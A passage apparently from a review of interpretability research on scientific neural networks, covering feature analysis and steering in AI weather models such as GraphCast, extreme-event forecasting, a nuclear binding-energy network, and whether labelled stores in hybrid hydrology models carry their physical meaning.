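Many of the features varied with the time of day or the season. Some were active over deserts in the early morning, over rainforests during the day, or along the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Two features followed the extent of sea ice through the year, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. Sea ice is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers it from the atmosphere, though they stress that they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast also receives information about time and place, so the features could instead represent "cold season at high latitude", which would track the ice fairly well because ice extent follows the seasons closely. Testing the features on years with unusually little ice for the season would distinguish the two explanations.

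Other features follow the mesh instead of the weather. GraphCast's designers built the mesh by splitting each of the 20 triangular faces of an icosahedron into four smaller triangles, then splitting the new triangles the same way, for six rounds in total. Nodes from the early rounds have more and longer connections, and some features are active mainly at nodes in special positions in this pattern. These features reflect how engineers built the model and correspond to nothing in the atmosphere. Nobody knows yet whether they make the forecasts worse.

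To find out how much of this came from training, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on a GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, because the input weather data have those cycles. A feature that follows the seasons is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything. When they compared the 20 most active features of each network by eye, the untrained network's features mainly marked particular regions of the globe, while the trained network's looked much more like weather.

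MacMillan and Ouellette tested how well each feature alone could predict whether a node lay inside a tropical cyclone, using maps on which people had marked cyclones from 2019 to 2021. They measured success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged nodes that lie in a cyclone and the share of cyclone nodes that are flagged. The best feature scored 0.48 out of a possible 1, and the best single activation scored 0.01. That feature was active in all the major ocean basins and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida and Typhoon Hagibis.

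A score of 0.48 means that, if the two shares were equal, about half the flagged nodes would lie outside any marked storm. But nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to one, so chance could not produce such a score. A feature draws on all 512 activations at once, so comparing it with a linear probe on all 512 would be fairer than comparing it with single activations.

For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain, a single activation scored 0.30, better than one of the autoencoders. For atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system diverts the usual flow, no feature scored above 0.1. GraphCast may represent blocking in a way this method can't find, or may not represent it as a distinct phenomenon.

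### Making Hurricane Ida stronger

A feature that follows cyclones may have no effect on the forecast. To test this, MacMillan and Ouellette intervened on the cyclone feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021 as the storm was rapidly intensifying. At layer 8, they multiplied the feature's strength *α<sub>c</sub>* by 1 + *γ* and left the rest of the activations alone. This amounts to replacing **v** with

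**v** + *γα<sub>c</sub>***w**<sub>*c*</sub>,

where **w**<sub>*c*</sub> is the feature's direction. Where the feature is inactive, *α<sub>c</sub>* is zero and nothing changes. They ran the forecast for ten days with seven values of *γ* between −0.5 and 0.5, making the same edit in each of the 40 six-hour steps.

Larger values of *γ* produced stronger winds and lower central pressure in the predicted storm. Except at the largest setting, Ida kept roughly its normal path and still weakened over land. Other cyclones responded similarly. At *γ* = 0.5, the storm intensified until it became unphysical. The repeated edit may have contributed, because a stronger storm activates the feature more, and the next step multiplies that larger value again.

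MacMillan and Ouellette then checked the edited forecasts against three physical relations. The first is mass continuity, which requires air that flows together horizontally to leave vertically:

∇<sub>h</sub> · **v**<sub>h</sub> + ∂*ω*/∂*p* = 0,

where **v**<sub>h</sub> is the horizontal wind, *p* is pressure and *ω* is the rate at which the pressure of a rising or sinking parcel of air changes. The second is hydrostatic balance, ∂*p*/∂*z* = −*ρg*, by which the pressure at any height *z* supports the weight of the air above (*ρ* is the air's density and *g* the acceleration due to gravity). Both held approximately over a range of edits. Neither holds exactly even in ERA5, and hydrostatic balance is least accurate where air moves up and down quickly, as it does in a hurricane.

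The third, gradient wind balance, is specific to rotating storms:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *v*²/*r* + *fv*.

Here *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, which dips towards the centre of the storm, *r* is the distance from the centre, *v* is the speed of the circling wind, and *f* accounts for the Earth's rotation. At Ida's latitude *f* is about 0.00007 per second. A wind of 40 metres per second at a distance of 100 kilometres requires a pressure force of 0.016 + 0.0028 = 0.0188 metres per second squared, and a wind of 44 metres per second requires 0.0224. A 10 per cent stronger wind therefore requires a 19 per cent stronger pressure force, so an edit that scaled both by the same amount would break the balance. For moderate values of *γ*, GraphCast's wind and pressure changed together as the equation requires.

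This is good evidence that the forecast depends on the feature, but weaker evidence that the feature represents a cyclone as a physical object. As MacMillan and Ouellette point out, the balance may come from the model's ability to repair a disturbed state. Eight more layers process the activations after the edit, and the whole network processes the altered forecast at the next step. This later processing might turn almost any crude edit towards stormier conditions into a realistic storm.

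In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) converted the activations after each layer into a weather map. For each layer, they fitted a linear transformation with an offset that puts the activations into the form the model's final stage takes as input. In GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, large weather patterns settled in earlier layers than finer ones. Large-scale winds and pressures stayed in balance throughout, but smaller-scale ones came into balance only in the later layers. A hurricane's core is small on this scale, so GraphCast's later layers seem to make the kind of adjustments that could tidy up an edited storm.

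However, GraphCast does not repair everything. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* tested the effect of adding random noise to the starting weather.

In this 2026 benchmark, Aurora removed the noise and produced realistic forecasts even when it started from a picture of a cat, but GraphCast's errors grew exponentially at first and its forecasts remained badly disturbed. Random noise is a much cruder disturbance than a small push along one feature, so the question remains open. A useful control would push the activations equally hard in other directions. If those pushes also produced stronger storms in perfect balance, the effect would not be specific to the cyclone feature.

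### More storms, and a heatwave

Later work on GraphCast suggests that the idea of a single cyclone feature is too simple. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared features with the position, intensity and pressure-field shape of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. At layer 8, the feature that best matched position had a median F1 of 0.51, and the next three scored 0.20, 0.19 and 0.15. The best one also matched the pressure pattern fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.64. This feature was weak while Hurricane Dorian was forming, reached an F1 of 0.85 when the storm was strong, and faded before the storm did.

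To measure how widely each property is spread across features, they gave each feature a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the total match and calculated 1/Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*². This equals 1 if one feature accounts for the whole match and *n* if *n* features contribute equally. The result was about 19 for position, 60 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The high value for intensity may reflect the measure more than GraphCast, because a feature was credited with matching intensity if its scaled strength was closer to the storm's scaled intensity than a constant zero would be. A feature that stayed near the same moderate value for every storm could meet that condition.

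Liu, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with five autoencoders at each of the 16 layers. The leading features changed, but position and pressure pattern always shared some of them. In the first seven layers, the leading feature matched the cyclone's present position at least as well as its position six hours later. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the later position better. Any network that receives the present position and outputs a later one must switch from one to the other somewhere, so this pattern could arise whether or not the layers move the storm forward in time somewhat as a physical simulator does. The researchers also point out that a match does not show that GraphCast uses the features. They cite a parallel study by Mathai and colleagues, in which features for atmospheric rivers tracked the rivers' intensity and persisted through the layers.

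Another approach changes the autoencoder. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) argues that weather has thresholds that a standard autoencoder handles badly. The standard design passes every feature's value through the same function, max(0, *z*). Cheon instead gave each feature its own flexible curve, fitted during training, and applied the method to SONNY, a small weather model with 20.5 million parameters. Of 1,024 possible features, 975 were in use, compared with 566 for the standard design, but the two totals were counted using different definitions of "in use". The standard autoencoder also reconstructed the activations slightly better.

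One feature was concentrated over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave. The closest match from the standard autoencoder lay over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut, both designs produced a feature within 3 degrees of the storm's centre, so the flexible curves made little difference there. Cheon then added the heatwave feature's direction to SONNY's activations. At the strongest setting, the 24-hour forecast for Europe became 1.4 °C warmer on average, and more than 3 °C warmer in parts of France and Spain. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added. Pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere also changed, as they do in real heatwaves.

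That is evidence that the network uses the feature, but the feature comes from the last full-width block, where little processing remains before the output. The paper's abstract says that steering confirmed the typhoon feature, but its reported experiments steer only the heatwave feature. The paper also describes a "push–pull" circuit in which two features in an early layer drive the heatwave feature. The evidence for this circuit is correlations of 0.90 and −0.90 over 500 days, but the features may be correlated only because they respond to the same weather.

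### Experiments on an artificial atmosphere

Researchers can also test a weather model without looking inside it, by giving it situations that never occur and for which theory predicts the outcome. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, a transformer trained on ERA5. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day. If *N* is the model and **x̄** the average state, they computed each step as

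**x**(*t* + 1) = *N*(**x**(*t*)) − [*N*(**x̄**) − **x̄**] + **f**.

The bracket subtracts the change that the model would make to the average state, so that state stays constant unless it is disturbed. They then introduced a local disturbance, either in the starting state or as a steady forcing **f**. They expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in training had prevented this.

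The disturbances spread at realistic speeds. The hardest test began with the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, about 5 kilometres up, lowered by 100 metres in one region, with no matching wind. Air should start flowing into the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it circles the low. After one hour, the model had winds of about 5 metres per second blowing inwards. After three hours, they had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise. After six, they blew almost parallel to the contours of the low, which had partly filled.

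Pangu-Weather consists of separately trained networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, although its hourly sequence looks like a simulation of the process. The six-hour network predicts the final pattern directly, without passing through the states that the one-hour and three-hour networks produce. The networks agree on the course of events, but we can infer little from this agreement about the steps inside any of them.

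In the other tests, weak heating in the tropics produced the waves that theory predicts, and a disturbance over the North Pacific grew into realistic winter storms. Atlantic lows grew into hurricanes only if they began at least about 5 hectopascals deep. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a low that would otherwise have intensified died out. Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model encodes realistic physics. The agreement is qualitative, because they compared the model's behaviour with theory and earlier studies, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model.

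*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) found larger differences between models. The researchers ran four of them for 30 days, then inserted real temperatures and checked whether the winds and pressure surfaces adjusted. Pressure heights responded to temperature in three of the four. Aurora and Prithvi WxC, another large general-purpose model, responded most strongly and GraphCast most weakly. The 37-level version of GraphCast, which MacMillan and Ouellette edited, became unstable at the top of the atmosphere until the researchers stopped inserting temperatures there.

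### Weather beyond the record

The same physical laws apply to record heat and ordinary days, so a model that used them should handle both. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every place and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records, including 162,751 for heat. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, FuXi, mostly beat the leading European physics-based forecast, HRES, on ordinary days, but HRES was better on records at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues see this as a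 structural failure to extrapolate.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that reading. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that these AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C and the record is 41. The best forecast by squared error is 40, which is 2 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 42 and 4 degrees too low if it reaches 44. Even the best forecast therefore has an error that grows with the margin over the record. HRES simulates a single possible future, so it can forecast 44.

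The remedy is to compare ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues did this for record heat in 2022. Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45 per cent of the records lay above every member of the European physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, so much of the gap on this measure came from errors that are easy to correct. The AI ensembles still did better than the corrected one on scores that also penalise false alarms.

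In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found a similar but more qualified result with four AI ensembles. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble for heat records, and 55 to 62 per cent better for thresholds far beyond the old records. But only 28 cases of such extreme heat occurred, and most of the gain came from not predicting records on days that had none. When the extreme heat occurred, two of the four AI ensembles were clearly worse by a common measure. Results for wind were mixed.

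They also found that the choice of reference data could reverse the ranking of the older models for temperature. The AI models beat HRES on record heat and cold when judged against ERA5, on which they had trained, but HRES did better when judged against the European centre's own analyses. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that a local record need not be new to a global model, which may have been trained on the same weather elsewhere. GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 may be such a case. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* treats the rainfall as an event carried over from other regions. A "gray swan" is an extreme that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

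Tropical cyclones are a harder test of extrapolation, because the strongest storms may have no equal in the training data. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on such storms, and their study is among those that raised doubts about extrapolation. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined newer ensembles in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. In 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms, but it made peak winds too weak. After the researchers corrected for such biases, wind and pressure varied together much as they do in the reference data, even though training had scored each variable and each place separately and had never directly rewarded the right combination.

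ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds, so a network that learned from it perfectly would do the same. The weak winds therefore need not reflect missing physics. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on historical storm records as well as global weather data. Its forecasts of track, intensity and size for 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event. It did this with weather inputs far coarser than those of regional physics-based models.

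Errors on extremes can therefore come from the training target, the data or the evaluation method, as well as from the lack of a physical mechanism. Apparent successes are just as hard to interpret. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until a weather model turned it west like Hurricane Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. The storm looks plausible, but no observation can confirm that the atmosphere would have produced it.

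### Quantity, law and use

The studies of weather models give uneven support to the three conditions for physical interpretability, which the table lists as quantity, law and use.

| Study | Quantity | Law | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan and Ouellette, sea ice | correlation only | no test | no test |
| MacMillan and Ouellette, cyclones | moderate match | output stays in balance | yes, for storm strength |
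| Liu, Li and colleagues, cyclones | position and pressure pattern | no test | no test |
| Cheon, heatwave | one region and event | output changes plausibly | yes, for temperature |
| Hakim and Masanam | no test | output follows theory | no test |
| Record-breaking weather | no test | accuracy only | no test |

The entries under "law" all concern outputs, so they are evidence of physical consistency, but none shows that one internal quantity produces another in the way a law describes. Gradient wind balance would allow such a test. If researchers found separate activations for the pressure slope and the wind around a storm, they could raise the first by 19 per cent, as in the earlier example, and check whether the second rose by 10 per cent in a later layer.

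The test could well fail even in a model that forecasts perfectly. A physical simulator advances the whole atmosphere in many short steps, whereas GraphCast covers six hours in 16 layers that determine large patterns before small ones. Beylich and colleagues suggest that such models may interpolate between past weather situations, solve the known equations implicitly, or use a new representation of the physics. The evidence so far is consistent with each of these, and different parts of one model may work differently.

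### Rivers and atomic nuclei

In hydrology, Lees and colleagues also read soil moisture and snow from the activations of networks that predict river flow. As with GraphCast's sea ice, a successful reading supports only the first condition.

A study of atomic nuclei went further. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 nuclei from the number of protons *Z* and the number of neutrons *N*. One of these properties is the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have long approximated it by a sum of five terms. With *A* = *Z* + *N*,

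*E* = *a*<sub>V</sub>*A* − *a*<sub>S</sub>*A*<sup>2/3</sup> − *a*<sub>C</sub>*Z*(*Z* − 1)/*A*<sup>1/3</sup> − *a*<sub>A</sub>(*N* − *Z*)²/*A* + *δ*(*N*, *Z*).

The terms stand for the nucleus's volume, its surface, the repulsion between protons, the imbalance between protons and neutrons, and the tendency of both kinds of particle to form pairs.

The networks received each number as a token, so they had to learn that 50 protons come between 49 and 51, just as the networks in the orbit experiments had to learn the order of the position bins. The networks that did best on unseen nuclei arranged the numbers in order along a spiral, with even and odd numbers separated. When Kitouni and colleagues stretched the spiral, all the predicted energies shifted together, much as they would with a larger volume term. Widening it made the energy fall more steeply on either side of the most stable nuclei,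 an effect they link to the imbalance term. These interventions suggest that the predictions depend on the spiral.

They also split the activations of the second-to-last layer into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. One component closely resembled the volume term and another the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that the formula lacks but the nuclear shell model, a later theory, predicts. The last layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, just as the formula adds up its terms, which is some evidence that the network learned the law as well as the quantities.

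The match cannot be complete, because principal components are uncorrelated by construction, whereas *A* and *A*<sup>2/3</sup> rise together across all nuclei. Two components therefore could not match the volume and surface terms separately. Kitouni and colleagues also used symbolic regression to turn the network's components into a new formula, which predicted binding energies better than the textbook one but was harder to interpret.

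## Models with physics built in: whether the labelled parts mean what they say

Kitouni and colleagues had to search a trained network for anything that resembled the terms of a nuclear formula. Engineers can avoid such a search by building a model around physical quantities and labelling its parts in advance. A model of a river, for instance, can have a part labelled "soil moisture". But if the model is trained only to predict the river's flow, that part may hold whatever number helps the prediction, even if it doesn't match the actual soil moisture.

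### Four designs for one river

Rainfall-runoff models predict a river's flow from the weather over its catchment, the land that drains into it. The simplest physical version treats the catchment as a leaking bucket. Let *S* be the stored water, *P* the rainfall, *E* the evaporation and *Q* the river's flow, all measured as depths of water over the catchment. Then

d*S*/d*t* = *P* − *E* − *Q*, with *Q* = *S*/*k*.

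The first equation is conservation of mass. In the second, a fuller bucket drains faster, so with 100 millimetres stored and *k* = 50 days, 2 millimetres a day drain into the river. Practical models of this type, which *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology* (2025) calls conceptual bucket models, connect several stores for snow, soil and groundwater.

A physics-informed neural network has such equations in its loss. If the network outputs the storage *Ŝ*(*t*), training minimises

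(mean squared error on measurements) + *λ* × mean of [d*Ŝ*/d*t* − *P* + *E* + *Ŝ*/*k*]².

The factor *λ* sets the weight of the second term, the penalty for breaking the law. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, call this penalty a soft constraint, because it steers training towards solutions that obey the equation but does not exclude others. The trained network may still break the law slightly everywhere, or badly at times that training did not cover. The equation also does not determine how much water is stored. In a dry spell without evaporation, *Ŝ* = 0 satisfies it, so the network needs at least one measurement of storage. Like the penalty for the mass on a spring, this one restricts the network's output but not its internal steps.

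A hard constraint limits what the model can compute at all. To conserve mass, for example, a network can output one number *z<sub>i</sub>* for each place the stored water can go, and convert these numbers into shares,

*f<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>,

which are always positive and add up to 1. With shares of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, a store of 100 millimetres keeps 95, loses 3 to the air and sends 2 to the river. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, gives the general form for many stores:

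d**x**/d*t* = *B***q** + **p** − **e** − **o** + **j**.

Here **x** lists the stores and **q** the flows between them, while **p**, **e**, **o** and **j** are rain, evaporation, outflow to the river and other exchanges across the catchment's boundary. Each column of *B* has −1 for the store that loses water and +1 for the store that gains it, so internal flows cancel when the stores are added up. This guarantees only that the model conserves mass, which would still be true if it sent half the soil's water into the air every day. Bearing networks with physically shaped filters are another example of a hard constraint.

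Hybrid models keep the bucket equations and use a neural network to set their parameters. They are also called differentiable models, because training calculates how the error in the flow changes with the network's weights, through the bucket equations. The network is usually an LSTM, which carries a memory from one day to the next. *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs* (2022) used one to set parameters of HBV, a well-known bucket model, some of them with a new value every day. All the predicted flow must then pass through the stores, but the network can still produce almost any flow by varying *k* daily. With 100 millimetres in store, *k* = 20 gives a flow of 5 millimetres and *k* = 100 gives 1.

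In a concept bottleneck, one network predicts a few named quantities from the input, and a second network predicts the output from those quantities alone:

**ĉ** = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *h*(**ĉ**).

Training penalises errors in both the prediction *ŷ* and the estimated concepts **ĉ**, so it requires examples with measured concepts. The design guarantees that the input affects the prediction only through **ĉ**. If one concept is soil moisture, a hydrologist can replace the model's estimate with a measured value and get a new prediction.

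### A river model that makes no sense

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested whether a hybrid model's physical part constrains its network. They trained on daily records from British catchments for 1980 to 1997 and tested on 669 catchments for 1998 to 2008. Hydrologists usually score such models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(*Q*<sub>observed</sub> − *Q*<sub>predicted</sub>)² / Σ(*Q*<sub>observed</sub> − *Q*<sub>mean</sub>)²,

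which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow.

They combined an LSTM with three physical models. The first was a standard bucket model with separate stores for snow, soil and three speeds of flow. The second had a single bucket. The third, which they called "NonSense", sent water through the slow groundwater store, then a faster one, then the soil, and from there into the river.

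| Physical part | NSE, fixed parameters | NSE, parameters set daily by LSTM | Correlation of soil store with soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bucket model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | 0.90, read by a probe |

All figures are medians over catchments, and the last column refers to the versions with an LSTM. With fixed parameters, the score falls as the physics gets worse, but with the LSTM the single bucket does better than the standard model. Even NonSense with the LSTM beats the fixed-parameter standard model in 60 per cent of catchments. A good flow prediction from a hybrid model is therefore poor evidence that its physical part is right.

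The soil moisture comparison was meant to test the label, using data the models had never received. The correlation with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions, was 0.86, but the soil store in NonSense scored 0.85, so the high correlation does little to support the label. Acuña Espinoza's team attribute NonSense's high score to the fact that soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, which every model receives. Almost any store that fills in wet weather and empties in dry weather will correlate with soil moisture. Correlation also does not measure whether the amount of water is right, and ERA5-Land is the output of a model.

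The hybrid scored 0.86 on soil moisture, the same as the standard bucket model with fixed parameters. The probe that Lees and colleagues fitted to a plain LSTM did better than both, though fitting it required soil moisture data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues still think that a well-designed physical part keeps some of its meaning. The soil store in their standard hybrid correlated at 0.96 with the same store in the model without a network.

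### How a network bypasses a store

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, looked at what the LSTM does to the physical part. The standard model's soil store releases water by the rule

outflow = inflow × (*s*/*s*<sub>max</sub>)<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *s* is the water in the soil and *s*<sub>max</sub> its capacity. If *s* equals *s*<sub>max</sub>, the ratio is 1 and all incoming water leaves at once, whatever the value of *β*. In one catchment, the LSTM in the NonSense hybrid kept *s*<sub>max</sub> close to *s* day after day, so new water passed almost straight through the soil store. It also adjusted another parameter so that the groundwater store stayed nearly constant. Together these changes turned a chain of three stores into something close to a single bucket with a delay.

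The capacity of real soil does not rise and fall with each storm, so in this model neither *s*<sub>max</sub> nor the soil store has its usual meaning. The standard hybrid had a similar problem in the same catchment, where its groundwater store went unused. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that correlation between a labelled store and outside data should not be the only standard of evidence, because the rule that gave the store its label may no longer apply.

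They also trained hybrids on artificial flow data, generated from a single store whose outflow was *S*<sup>1.2</sup>/24, so that the right structure was known. When the physical part had this form, the LSTM kept the parameters almost constant at their true values. When it had an extra threshold, the LSTM set the threshold to zero and recovered the true values of the other parameters. When it had the wrong form, *S*/*k*, the LSTM raised *k* at low flow and lowered it at high flow. All these models fitted the flow almost perfectly, so only the movement of the parameters showed which structure was right. The artificial data contained no noise, however, so this test was easier than one on a real catchment.

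To measure how hard the network has to work against its physical part, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues calculated the entropy of the LSTM's 64 activations,

*H* = −∫ *p*(**h**) log *p*(**h**) d**h**,

where *p*(**h**) is the distribution of the activations over time. Entropy is higher when the activations spread over a wider range of values. In 91 per cent of 671 British catchments, it was lowest for the LSTM without any physics, which they take to mean that the physical part usually made prediction harder. The standard hybrid had the lowest entropy in only 8 catchments.

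But low entropy does not show that a structure is right. NonSense had the lowest median entropy of the hybrids, apparently because it was the easiest to reshape. Entropy also depends on the scale of the activations. Halving all 64 activations would lower it by 64 × ln 2, or about 44 units, even if larger weights elsewhere kept the predictions the same. By comparison, the plain LSTM's median entropy differed from that of any hybrid by at most 40 units. The study's parameter plots are therefore more convincing than its entropy rankings.

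### Concept leakage

In the NonSense hybrid, the parameters carried information about the flow that the physical part could not supply. A similar problem in concept bottlenecks is called leakage. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), it occurs when the learned representation contains information outside the named concepts.

Suppose the first network in a bottleneck model predicts soil moisture, as a fraction of soil volume, and the second uses that value to predict river flow. An upstream dam releases water on certain days. The first network can identify those days from its inputs, but the model has no concept for the dam. The first network could round its estimate of soil moisture to two decimals and add 0.004 on release days. The second network would then predict normal flow for a soil moisture of 0.310 and high flow for 0.314. The soil moisture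 values would be off by less than 0.01, so they would pass almost any accuracy test.

The problem appears when someone relies on the label. A hydrologist measures a soil moisture of 0.310 on a release day and corrects the model's 0.314. The soil is hardly any drier than the model had estimated, but the predicted flow drops sharply because the correction has deleted the information about the dam. A real network would mix the two signals less neatly, making them harder to separate.

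*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of leakage from image recognition, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team within the concept "young" because this helps it classify the person as male. Leakage does not directly harm performance, so it is hard to detect from scores alone. The paper proposes comparing how well the learned concepts predict the final answer with how well the true concepts do. In the dam example, true soil moisture contains no information about release days, so any advantage the learned values have on those days comes from leakage.

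Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage between a concept and the final answer, and between one concept and another. They report that their scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, developed another measure and tested it mainly on synthetic data.

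One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Reducing soil moisture to "wet" or "dry" would remove the third decimal and the dam signal it carries, but also the difference between damp and saturated soil, which a flood forecast needs.

### Two numbers and their product

Even without leakage, the data may not determine what a labelled part should contain. Suppose a share *a* of the rain sinks into the groundwater, and a share *b* of that groundwater reaches the river while the rest leaves underground. The river's flow is then

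*Q* = *abP*.

If 10 millimetres of rain always produce 2 millimetres of flow, *ab* must be 0.2. But *a* = 0.4 with *b* = 0.5 fits perfectly, and so does *a* = 0.8 with *b* = 0.25. More records of rain and flow would only determine the product more precisely.

Training stops at whichever pair it reaches first. The slopes of the squared error (*Q* − *abP*)² are

−2*bP*(*Q* − *abP*) for *a* and −2*aP*(*Q* − *abP*) for *b*,

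and both are zero as soon as *ab* = 0.2. If training follows these slopes in small steps, *a*² − *b*² stays constant, so the starting values decide the result. Starting from 0.5 and 0.5, it ends at about 0.45 and 0.45. Starting from 0.9 and 0.3, it ends at about 0.88 and 0.23.

The difference doesn't matter as long as people use the model only to predict the effects of changes in the product. If paving halves the share of rain that sinks in, the first two pairs both predict that the flow will halve. But if a drainage scheme brings all the groundwater to the river, *b* becomes 1, and the first pair predicts a flow of 4 millimetres while the second predicts 8. Measuring how much rain reaches the groundwater would settle the question, because it determines *a* separately.

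The same problem arises in a real model that is trained on a sum. Water reaches the air from plants' leaves (transpiration) and by evaporation from soil and wet foliage. Satellite-based data give the total but not the shares. In *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) trained sets of ten hybrid models of the global water and carbon cycles on such data. When the ten models differed only in their random starting values, their estimates of transpiration's share of the total had a spread of only 0.03. Adding a loss term that pushed the transpiration estimates apart, in a way designed not to worsen the fit, increased the spread to 0.49. Every model still fitted the data better than the worst model in the ordinary set.

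Researchers often retrain a model a few times and treat agreement between the copies as a sign that the answer is reliable. That check would have been badly misleading here, because the copies agreed on a share that the data do not determine. Gikalo and colleagues tested only one model and one quantity, but their method could reveal the same weakness in others.

The layout of the stores can be uncertain too. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) arranged the same mass-conserving units either as a traditional bucket model or as a more flexible network. The two approaches selected the same layout in only 173 of 513 catchments, although their overall predictive performance differed little.

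### What ties a label to the soil

Other measurements may give a store its meaning if flow data cannot. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) built LandWM, a model of soil water in the southern Great Plains of the United States, in *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations*. They trained it on 70.8 million satellite observations without any soil moisture values. The observations came from one satellite that measures microwaves emitted by the ground and a group of satellites that pick up navigation signals reflected off the ground. LandWM has five labelled stores, including one for the top 5 centimetres of soil, and most of them follow mass-conserving rules.

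LandWM predicts a satellite's next measurement by converting the water in its top store into a microwave signal, using known equations for how wet soil reflects and emits microwaves. A neural network can adjust the result, but by no more than 2 kelvin for the emitted microwaves. An error in the amount of stored water therefore makes the predicted signal wrong, and the network cannot fully correct a large error.

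The researchers then compared the top store with buried sensors at 28 weather and climate stations not used in training. The median correlation over time was 0.82. When they replaced the sensor equations with ordinary neural networks, LandWM forecast the satellite measurements just as well, but the correlation with the buried sensors fell to 0.32. A linear probe fitted to the station data could still recover soil moisture from the activations, with a correlation of 0.81, so the information was still in the model but no longer in the store labelled for it. Both versions conserved mass, so the match between the label and the store's contents came from the sensor equations rather than from conservation.

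The store also has to respond correctly to rain. Li, Qi and colleagues added a storm of 20 to 50 millimetres to the model's input and compared its effect with that of natural storms of the same size. The natural storms raised moisture at the buried sensors by a median of 0.108, as a fraction of soil volume. They also tested a version of the model that replaced the mass-conserving rules with a general-purpose network.

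| Artificial storm over | LandWM | General-purpose version |
|---|---|---|
| One 9-kilometre cell | 0.128 | 0.002 |
| The whole region | 0.035 | 0.112 |

Each version responds well to one kind of storm and badly to the other. In LandWM, the share of rain that soaks into a cell depends partly on the rain in neighbouring cells, which makes little physical sense. A variant without this dependence gave about 0.05 in both cases, only half the measured response. A store can therefore hold the right quantity and still follow the wrong law. If the researchers had tested only single cells, LandWM would have looked right.

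Agreement over time is also easier than agreement over space. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) compared the stores of a mass-conserving model of a snowy catchment with soil moisture estimates from satellite data. The two rose and fell together, but the locations of the wettest ground differed substantially. The satellite product may explain part of the difference, since it relies more on its own land model when snow covers the ground.

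### Testable and correctable

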